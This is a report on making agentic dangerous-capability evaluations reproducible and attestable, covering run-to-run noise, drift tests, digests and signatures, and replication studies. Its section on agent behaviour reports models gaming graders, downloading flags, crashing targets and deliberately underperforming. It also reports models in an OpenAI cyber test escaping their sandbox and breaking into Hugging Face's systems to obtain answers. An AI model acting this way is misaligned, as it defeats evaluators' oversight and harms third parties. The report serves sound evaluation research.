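# Reproducible and attestable environments for dangerous capability evaluations of agents

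## What has to be checkable in an agent evaluation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack. Many of these evaluations now test agents, which are language models that act over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a browser, and reading the results. The score depends on the model and on the software, machines, network and grading code around it, and an outsider usually cannot inspect or rebuild any of that. An evaluation is reproducible if another party can repeat it and get a matching result. It is attestable if the evaluator can supply evidence of what ran that others can check.

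According to the CSIS explainer *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a skill, however impressive, is a dangerous capability only when it weakens an obstacle that had kept a particular actor from causing a particular harm. A useful evaluation therefore names the harm, the actor and the obstacle, and reports how much human help the model still needed.

### Who acts on the result

Developers are the first to act on evaluation results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated High in a risk area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model rated Critical also requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding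 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that a model called Astra met this threshold, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By September it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release.

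Governments use these results too. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold, and developers may then volunteer up to 30 days of government access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. According to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how agencies would report results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the European Union, the Commission has had the power to demand information, access to models and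 recalls since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Public institutes also test models from other countries. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint study of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

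A score that is too low may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards its ability calls for, while an inflated score leads to unnecessary safeguards that can get in users' way. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Changes in scores over time are also easy to misread. OpenAI reported 27% for GPT-5 on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). To attribute the whole rise to the models, a reader has to assume that the tasks, tools and time limits stayed the same.

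### One run from start to finish

An invented suite of 100 capture-the-flag tasks can serve as an example. In each task, the agent must break into a practice machine and find a hidden string, the flag. The practice machines run in containers, which isolate their files and programs from the rest of the computer. The stored package of files and programs that a container starts from is called an image. The model runs on someone else's servers, and the evaluator reaches it through a hosted interface. A small grading program checks the flags. Real suites are similar. For example, Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* packages 13 challenges from Google DeepMind's evaluations, on topics including web applications, databases and password cracking.

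In task 37, for example, the practice machine runs a small web shop with a faulty login page, and the flag is stored in the shop's database. The harness, the software that manages the test, loads the task's instructions, its limits on time and output, and the correct flag. It starts two containers, one with the shop and one with an attacker's command line. The environment consists of these containers, their files and services, and the private network between them.

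The scaffold is the code that turns the model into an agent. It sends the model server a first message containing the instructions and a list of available tools. The server returns text containing a tool call, such as a command to scan the shop for open ports. The harness runs that command in the attacker's container, the scaffold sends the output back to the model, and the loop continues until the agent submits a string or reaches a limit. In Inspect, UK AISI's open-source harness, the model and the harness sit outside the isolated area and only the tool calls execute inside it, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. One run therefore spans at least the model's servers, the evaluator's machine and the containers.

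At the end, the grader compares the submitted string with the correct one and records a pass or a fail. The harness saves the transcript, a full record of the model's outputs, tool calls and tool results. If the model passes 41 of the 100 tasks, its score is 41.

The grader in this example checks a string, and the evaluator infers a break-in from it. The inference fails if the agent got the string some other way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws a related distinction between the transcript and the outcome: an agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. (Anthropic also uses "agent harness" for the scaffold, so it is worth checking which piece of software a given author means by "harness".)

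### Four properties that go by one name

People who call an evaluation reproducible may mean any of these:

- *Rebuildable*: another party, starting from the same source and instructions, gets an identical environment, byte for byte.
- *Repeatable*: a second run gives a score within a margin that the evaluator has stated.
- *Traceable*: a record shows where every part came from, in which version, and who made it.
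- *Verifiable*: someone who distrusts the evaluator can check that these parts, and no others, produced the published result.

The margin depends on how much the number of solved tasks varies between runs. Let p_i be the chance that the agent solves task i in one attempt. If the tasks are independent, the number solved has variance Σ p_i(1 − p_i). For 100 tasks with an average success rate of 40%, the variance is largest when every task has a 40% chance, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.9 tasks. The standard deviation is zero when the agent always solves 40 tasks and never solves the other 60. In the worst case, two honest single runs of the same test can easily differ by 10 points, and about one pair in twenty will differ by 14 or more. Averaging ten attempts per task reduces that 14-point difference to a little over 4 points. However, Anthropic notes that if several attempts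 run out of memory on the same machine, they fail together. The attempts are then not independent, and the spread is wider than the formula predicts.

Suppose a second team rebuilds all 100 images exactly but scores 22 instead of 41. The score is not repeatable, even though the environment is rebuildable. One likely cause is the hosted model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state because of numerical compression, software bugs or a changed configuration. Outputs also vary even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because of how providers batch requests.

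Two evaluations can also produce the same score in different environments, which is easier to overlook. If the build instructions fetch the newest version of a database program, two teams working a month apart will get different files. Both may still score 41, but only by luck, because no task happened to depend on what changed. The next update could break ten tasks.

Neither good records nor verification is enough on its own. A manifest, the list of an evaluation's inputs, can name the exact version of every package and still be useless for a rebuild once a supplier withdraws one of those versions. The evaluator also writes the manifest, and even an accurate-looking one doesn't rule out that the evaluator ran the suite five times and published the lowest score, or tested a weaker model. Proof that a certain image ran doesn't show what went into the image if nobody kept a record, and the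 score from a single proven run could still fall anywhere in that 14-point spread.

Official definitions blend these properties. In the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), reproducibility means obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is mostly repeatability. A developer may demonstrate it through successful reproduction by independent third parties, through peer review, or by giving the regulator enough of the code, data and environment. None of these options requires proof that the files handed over were the ones that ran. Guidance for agents is even less settled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes agents from its document's scope and refers readers to other sources, including a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought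 comments on that draft, described consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

A test can have all four properties and still measure the wrong thing. In May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals corrected a database task that had asked the agent for an administrator's "password hash", a scrambled form of the password, although the flag was the plain-text password. An agent that took the instruction literally could fail every time, even in a perfectly rebuilt environment.

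A larger worry is that results on practice machines may be a poor guide to results on real ones. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that current tests cover only the basics and are far from measuring danger in a real environment. Slater has a commercial interest in this view, but OpenAI's experience also supports it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system.

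### What can make a result wrong

Honest mistakes by the evaluator can change a score greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. When a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic treats this as a sign that the task is broken. Mistakes can also raise a score. In some internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading files left behind by earlier attempts.

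A developer may want a low score, since a high one brings delay and expense. It can get one without falsifying any results, by giving the agent a clumsy scaffold or a short time limit, or by leaving the model's refusals switched on. The EU code addresses this by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning serious work to draw out what a model can do, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Replication by outsiders would be a stronger check, but developers have promised little of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on that criterion, because the company commits to working with third-party evaluators only when it considers this necessary.

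Evaluators also have interests, and one who wants a striking number can report the best of several runs, or count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. The 65% figure is a legitimate measure of the risk from a patient attacker, but it is misleading to label it a "success rate". Government evaluators also face the problem of checking their own work. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that under the US order the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside party is in a position to catch errors. It proposes federally funded research centres as assessors because they have no stake in the result.

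The operators of the machines can also affect the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, found that bugs and instability at model providers were its biggest source of evaluation errors. Some providers cut responses off early or returned nothing. In one case a reasoning-effort setting was not passed on correctly, so the model performed alike at all three levels. These were accidents, but whoever controls the machines that host the containers could also alter files, memory or logs on purpose.

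The agent's behavior also has to be checkable, because an agent can pass a task by cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts for cases where a model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the evaluator had built it. They distinguish solution contamination, where the agent gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring code without doing the task. On Cybench, a capture-the-flag suite, at least 0.3% of logs showed a success due to cheating; NIST gives the example of GPT-5 downloading a flag from an online write-up. The figure was 4.8% on an internal suite about known software flaws, where agents crashed the target server with a flood of requests instead of exploiting the flaw. UK AISI found rates on cyber tasks from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to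 The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, but these are not comparable with CAISI's figures, which count only cheating that worked.

The worst known case came to light in July 2026. CSIS recounts that models in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations exploited an unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain the test's solutions. A score obtained this way is worthless as a count of tasks solved, though the break-in was better evidence of hacking ability than the test was. An agent can also lower its score by detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* counts as deception. Checking files and machines, however carefully, will not reveal this.

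### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one byte gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest as the first. The evaluator in the example can list the digests of all 100 images in a manifest and publish only the manifest's digest. If anyone swaps an image, its digest changes, and the updated manifest no longer matches the published digest. A digest is a poor way to hide a short secret, because someone who suspects that a flag is one of a million strings can hash them all and compare. A digest also doesn't show who made a file, whether the file is any good, or whether anyone ran it.

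A digital signature ties a statement to a key. The signer generates a linked pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer's software computes the signature from the statement and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. For example, an evaluator might sign the statement that a suite with a given manifest digest, run on a given model, scored 41. The check fails if someone later changes 41 to 14, but it still passes if the evaluator lied about the score when signing. The signature therefore makes the evaluator answerable for the claim but doesn't show that the claim is true. It also depends on the private key staying secret and on the reader having good grounds for believing whose key it is. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a machine, also use signatures,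 but the key is inside the chip, where the evaluator can't access it, and it signs a statement of which software the machine loaded.

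## Measuring how far a score moves when the environment changes

A changed digest shows that two files differ, but not whether the difference affects the score. A newer text editor in the attacker's container may have no effect on the score, while a smaller memory limit may lower it by several points. To find out, an evaluator has to run the suite in both environments and compare the difference in scores with the spread between repeated runs in the same environment.

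Most of the evidence comes from coding benchmarks, especially SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a Python project and automated tests check the fix. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran it 120 times to measure ordinary randomness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, moved more than 80 benchmarks onto Harbor, a common harness, and checked whether the move changed the scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports Anthropic's experiments with processor and memory limits. The fullest account for cyber tasks is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a project of institutes from eight countries and the European Commission.

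| Layer | A documented case | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and serving software | MiniMax, a developer, measured a 23-point gap on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard chat interface | Epoch AI |
| Sampling settings | DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at a temperature (randomness setting) of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
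| Scaffold | Switching scaffolds made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI |
| Tools | On one set of cyber tasks, a model without its Python tool used about 120 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models process | Seah and colleagues |
| Container image and packages | Reference solutions to 200 coding tasks all passed on one container platform; on another, two failed, one of them because a package download timed out | Shi and colleagues |
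| Processor and memory limits | The most and least generous setups differed by 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work | *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* |
| Clock | One reference solution fails seasonally; in a test of making code faster, 13 of 102 fail because timings vary | Shi and colleagues |
| Task text | A prompt named the file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a result | Seah and colleagues |
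| Grader | Tests for a coding task required log messages in a format that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution failed | Shi and colleagues |

The table includes only cases that someone thought worth reporting, and they come from different suites and models, so it can't rank the layers. Epoch AI judges that the execution environment usually matters much less than the scaffold, unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat on many tasks.

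### Ordinary randomness

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely one. Even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token, the same input often produces different outputs, because computers round the results of additions and the order of the additions then matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a model server, the order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Bjarnason and colleagues list number precision, parallel processing, hardware-specific optimisations and batching among the causes of this variation, citing 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues and by Horace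 He of Thinking Machines Lab.

For an agent, one different token can change the whole run. In one task, the agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then the agent wrote that it would search for the class in one run and that it would check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

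Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same configuration is run repeatedly. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it tuned for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and the 123-billion-parameter Devstral 2. They tested each model in two scaffolds, at temperature 0 and at its developer's suggested temperature, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on 500 tasks, producing 60,000 transcripts. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where Qwen3-32B in one scaffold ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

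Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a score repeatable, and it can change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 (see the table), while Devstral 2 scored about the same at both settings. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has little reason to accept such a loss in exchange for less variable results.

The study used coding tasks and mid-sized open models that were well short of the frontier. Both scaffolds also kept the whole conversation in view. Many production agents summarise earlier steps in long conversations, and the study doesn't show how that affects the spread. Consistency depended on the scaffold as well as the model. In one scaffold, Devstral 2 had a 63.5% success rate and would solve 49.1% of the tasks five times out of five. In the other, at temperature 0, giving Devstral 2 five attempts instead of one raised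 its share of solved tasks by 24.9 percentage points, the largest such gain in the study. DeepSWE-preview, in that second scaffold and at its suggested temperature, had a 34.4% success rate and would solve 15.5% of the tasks five times out of five.

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the size of the score change they want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 15.7σ²/δ² runs in each environment, where σ is the standard deviation between runs in points. With the median σ of 1.5 in this study, detecting a 5-point change takes 2 runs per environment, a 2-point change takes 9, and a 1-point change takes 36. Developers often do fewer runs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, gives the mean of four runs and cites infrastructure noise as the reason for not relying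 on one.

### A test for drift

The variance formula for the number of tasks solved in one run, Σ p_i(1 − p_i), extends to an average success rate over N fixed tasks with m attempts each. Averaging the attempts divides the variance by m, and reporting a share of the tasks instead of a count divides it by N²:

Var(score) = (1/N²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/m

The figures for DeepSWE-preview can be used to check the formula, because all of the spread between runs comes from tasks that it could either solve or fail. In one scaffold, it solved 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one, so 37.4% had mixed results. If p is the chance of solving a task and q = p(1 − p), the chance of mixed results in five attempts is 5q(1 − q). Since q can't exceed 1/4, the average q must lie between 0.075 and 0.10. For one run of 500 tasks, the formula then gives a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points.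 The measured value was 1.5, which is as close as can be expected from ten runs. A cruder calculation, which gives every task the same 34.4% chance of being solved, produces 2.1 points.

The formula describes the spread on these particular tasks, so generalising to other tasks of the same kind requires adding the variation in difficulty between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the total variance for N tasks with m attempts each as σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(Nm), where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same task. If the total number of attempts is fixed, it is therefore better to add tasks than to repeat each one more often. In the paper's example, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. In a drift test, however, the same tasks appear on both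 sides, so their difficulty cancels out.

To run the test, the evaluator subtracts each task's old success rate from its new one. The mean of these differences is the change in the suite's score. If nothing has drifted and the old and new environments had the same number of runs, their results are interchangeable, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. A short program can randomly flip the signs 10,000 times and count how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the repetitions, chance is a poor explanation for the change.

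With only one run on each side, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing two agents on the same tasks. It ignores every task whose outcome stayed the same. If a tasks went from pass to fail and b went from fail to pass, the statistic is

χ² = (|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Say the 100-task suite scored 41 last month and scores 33 today, with 14 tasks lost and 6 gained. The statistic is 49/20, or about 2.5, so this could well be noise. If the score is 22 today, with 24 lost and 5 gained, the statistic is 324/29, or about 11.2, and something has almost certainly changed.

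The average score can stay stable even if some tasks break, because others may become easier, so it helps to compare individual tasks too. Detecting a change in a single task takes many runs. With ten attempts in each environment, a fall from ten successes to none is unmistakable, but a fall from eight to three is not statistically significant even when only one task is tested (p is about 0.07 by Fisher's exact test). Among 100 tasks, a change of that size will sometimes occur by chance.

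All of this assumes that the runs are independent, but a problem at the model's provider affects every run made while it lasts. An evaluator can reduce the effect on the comparison by alternating between the old and new environments on the same days and with the same model, so that provider problems affect both environments similarly. This requires having kept the old images. A test may also find no drift because there were too few runs. To show that two scores agree, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies within a margin stated beforehand.

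### Changes in hosted models

A hosted model can change while every digest in the manifest stays the same. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure, therefore excludes vendors' model routers, which choose the model that answers each request and can change their choices without notice. The benchmark fixes the exact model version and the version of the agent's command-line program.

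A provider can change its serving software without changing the model's name. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts and found differences between hosts for every model it tried. The hosts served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. An outsider can rarely tell what a host has done. Epoch AI notes that existing methods for detecting numerical compression require a correctly configured copy of the model, knowledge of the host's software and control over settings that many hosts don't expose.

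A cheaper safeguard is a control model. The evaluator saves the weights and serving software of an open model and runs it through the suite on a machine of known configuration each time the hosted model is tested. If both models' scores fall, the environment is the likely cause. If only the hosted model's score falls, a change by the provider is more likely. However, the control can reveal damage only to tasks it could already solve, and it may be unable to solve the tasks that matter most for a dangerous capability.

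A provider can also change its safety filters without changing the model's weights. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), agents try to speed up the training and running of AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 has scores on only 10 of the 20 tasks, and its averages are computed from those 10. On the others, the provider's interface returned an error saying that the request might violate its safety policy. Filters seem more likely to interrupt a cyber evaluation, because instructions to break into a server look far more like misuse than these engineering tasks do. Evaluators could then mistake a stricter filter for a weaker model.

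Evaluators also differ on which interrupted runs to count. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), another test of making software faster, excludes runs cut off by a failure of the model's interface but scores runs in which the agent itself used up the memory. Mustahsan and colleagues count every timeout and unrecoverable error as a wrong answer, arguing that a user would experience it as one. Both rules are defensible, but they will produce different scores from the same transcripts.

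Memory limits can also distort scores. If a limit kills a program halfway through a sound solution, the recorded failure is weak evidence of the model's ability. For version 4.0 of their test, the Terminal-Bench maintainers adopted Anthropic's method. They first ran the tasks with far more time, processor power and memory than needed, then chose limits low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the results. Version 4.0 had fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. Most of the remaining errors were refusals by the model or answers that exceeded the length limit.

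### Two pipelines, one set of scenarios

The drift test compares two versions of one evaluation. A harder test is to have a second team rebuild the evaluation from a description. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes tried this in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes twelve office tasks, six designed by each institute, in which an agent comes across sensitive information. In one, the agent has to welcome new employees by email without passing on the passwords and health details in their predecessors' files. Both institutes ran each task ten times on each of the same three models. They shared the grading criteria and a fourth model that played the user and judged the results, but each built its own pipeline.

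The tasks measure careless handling of data, which is not a dangerous capability in this report's sense, but the difficulty of rebuilding a test is the same. On the Singapore scenarios, Model B was fully correct and fully safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's pipeline and in 21 of 60 in Korea's, or 58.3% against 35.0%. If all runs are independent, the comparison goes as follows:

- The pooled success rate is 56/120 = 0.467.
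- The standard error of the difference is √(0.467 × 0.533 × (1/60 + 1/60)) = 0.091.
- The difference of 0.233 is therefore z ≈ 2.6 standard errors from zero, with p ≈ 0.01.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 60 runs are ten repetitions of six scenarios, and a difference in how one pipeline sets up a scenario will shift all ten runs of that scenario in the same direction. Model B succeeded every time in both pipelines in one scenario, so the whole gap comes from the other five scenarios, where it succeeded in 25 of 50 runs in Singapore and 11 of 50 in Korea. This gap is also the largest of six, one for each combination of model and scenario set. For the other five combinations, the two pipelines differed by less than 5 points. Correcting for six comparisons raises p to about 0.06.

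Almost all of the gap comes from correctness. Model B was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's, but it completed the task correctly in only 35 and 21. The difference is smaller for individual correctness criteria, of which Model B met 91.3% in one pipeline and 85.6% in the other. A run counted only if it met every criterion, so this modest difference became a 23-point difference in the headline figure. Capture-the-flag tasks are also scored all-or-nothing, so an environment that makes each step slightly harder could lower their scores disproportionately too.

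Several differences between the pipelines could explain the result:

- Singapore's scaffold alternated between the agent and the simulated user. Korea's gave the agent a tool for asking the user questions, which it could decide not to use.
- Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. One step can produce several messages, so nobody can convert one limit into the other.
- Singapore connected the agent to mock or locally installed tools. Korea used live or locally installed ones, including a real workspace on Slack, the messaging service.
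- Singapore ran its own software, while Korea built on Inspect.

The two institutes also ended up with different sets of runs. On the Korean scenarios, between 4 and 8 of each model's 60 runs in Singapore's pipeline hit the limit, and the published percentages exclude them. Model C was fully correct in 34 of its 52 remaining runs, or 65.4%. Counting the eight excluded runs as failures would lower that to 56.7%. But none of the runs on the Singapore scenarios hit the limit, so excluded runs can't explain Model B's gap.

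Because everything changed at once, the comparison can't identify the cause. Finding it would require swapping one component at a time, for example by connecting Korea's scaffold to Singapore's tools. The institutes kept the differences on purpose, to see the same data-handling problems under different conditions. In effect, they measured how well a second team can reproduce a result when it gets the scenarios and criteria but not the code.

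### What the cyber exercise varied

The international joint exercise changed one setting at a time. For its cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on two capture-the-flag suites: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, with 79 easier ones. In the baseline, each model made ten attempts per task at a temperature of 0.7, with up to 2.5 million tokens and tools for running Python and Bash commands. The teams then tried temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, a limit of 5 million tokens, two other prompts, and removing either the Python or the Bash tools.

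Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results and found that only temperature had a clear effect, and only for Model E. Its average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The exercise's closing summary mistakenly attributes this sensitivity to Model F. Model F used extra settings that rule out unlikely tokens, which probably made it less sensitive to temperature. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes, although Model E hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench.

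That is only partly reassuring, because the variations were mild. When the teams removed the Python tool, they left Python on the machine, and the agents soon learned to start it from the command line. The teams tried only two alternative prompts, and most of the estimates had wide uncertainty.

Unplanned faults may have mattered more. In Intercode's Task 7, the agent had to fetch a file from the internet. Both models failed all ten times because the virtual machine couldn't find the site's address, although the file opened in an ordinary browser. The teams then searched the Intercode transcripts for signs of a virtual-machine bug, such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable", and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

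A keyword search can find an error message but cannot establish that it caused the failure, and Seah and colleagues believe that a more capable model would have found a way around most of these bugs. Still, the effect could be large. In the runs at a temperature of 1.0, Model F solved about 57% of Intercode and Model E about 68%. If the same shares apply there and every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, Model F would gain about 17 points and Model E about 4, enough to reverse their order. The true effect must be smaller, but a fault that both models face can still change their scores by different amounts, because an agent runs into a missing program only if it tries to use it.

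A language model scanning the transcripts also flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in very few of the easy ones. Some tasks may have looked hard because the environment lacked something they needed.

### Defects that survive a perfect rebuild

The Harbor project provides the largest test so far of whether a benchmark's scores stay the same when it moves to new software. For each benchmark, Shi and colleagues ran a "parity experiment". They gave the original and the Harbor version the same agent, model, tools, prompt and settings, ran each version three times by default, and accepted the new version if the means agreed within their standard errors. If not, they looked for the cause and tried again. Small differences in prompts, base images or scoring scripts had often moved a score by several points. Three runs of each version will miss small discrepancies,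 and a noisier benchmark passes more easily because its standard error is wider.

They then compared eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in two scaffolds (which they call "harnesses"). After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they estimated that model effects spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scaffold effects spanned 0.087. The ratio of about five to one depends on the choice of models, which ranged from small, cheap ones to the best available at the time. A more uniform group would have had a narrower range. The 8.7-point range for scaffolds is still larger than the gap between many models ranked next to each other. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of a selection of 82 difficult tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 19.5% in a generic one.

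To make that selection, Shi and colleagues had experts examine the hardest tasks in the collection, and the experts rejected about a third as broken. In four tasks from one suite, the grader waited for simulated events that the converted task never triggered, so every agent would run out of time. In another suite, the agent had to translate programs from C to Rust, and the grader rejected correct translations whose function definitions differed from those in the reference version. An exact rebuild of such a task has the same defect, so repeated runs will give the same wrong result.

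A common safeguard is to check that a task's reference solution passes. This catches missing packages and broken services but tends to miss an overly strict grader, because the reference solution has the details that the grader checks for. When Shi and colleagues ran the reference solutions for the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, 97% passed, 15 were invalid and 9 timed out. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

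OpenAI first used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and past attempts. Agents with access to the code then investigated these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers' found 249. Only flagged tasks were reviewed, so the real number could be higher. Some tests required details that the instructions never gave, some prompts omitted requirements or were misleading, and some tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

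Of these defects, strict tests and missing requirements lower scores, while thin tests raise them. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks even though 30% of those tasks were broken, so at least a third of the broken tasks must have counted as solved. This could have happened because the tests were weak, the model guessed an unstated requirement, or it had seen the solution in training.

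The effect of repairs is clearest on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including environments that had drifted as outside packages changed after release. Specifying the exact version of every package prevents much of this drift. They released the corrected tasks as version 2.1 and compared the scores of 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). A stable ranking helps someone choosing the best coding agent, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the score itself, and a 12-point change could move the model across that threshold.

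### From coding suites to dangerous capability suites

Cyber suites give noisier scores than SWE-bench Verified, largely because they have far fewer tasks. In the joint exercise, the standard deviation between attempts was 2.0 to 3.1 points on Cybench and reached 5.5 points on Intercode, against 0.7 to 1.8 points in the SWE-bench Verified study. By the variance formula, a suite of 79 tasks has about 2.5 times the standard deviation of one with 500 equally uncertain tasks. Intercode also had many uncertain tasks. In ten attempts at each, Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 and Model E on 39.

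Direct measurements on dangerous capability suites cover run-to-run spread, the effects of temperature, prompts, tools and token limits, and how often environment errors appear in failed runs. These measurements come from two open models that solved about a tenth of Cybench or less. Stronger models might be less sensitive because they find ways around obstacles, or more sensitive because they reach limits that weaker models never do.

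The evidence on memory limits, hosting providers, packages and clocks comes from coding suites and general question sets. Similar effects are reasonable to expect in cyber suites, because a practice machine in a container can also run out of memory and depends on packages that change, but any estimate of their size would be a guess. Unlike typical coding tasks, many cyber tasks also depend on the order in which services start and how quickly they respond, because they involve several machines.

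Coding studies also focus on average scores, while a danger threshold may depend on whether a model can do one particular thing at all. Results on such tasks tend to be unstable. GPT-4o answered 6.6% of questions correctly on the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions that require tools. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute about 70% of the variance there to differences between attempts at the same question. After ten failures in a row, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%.

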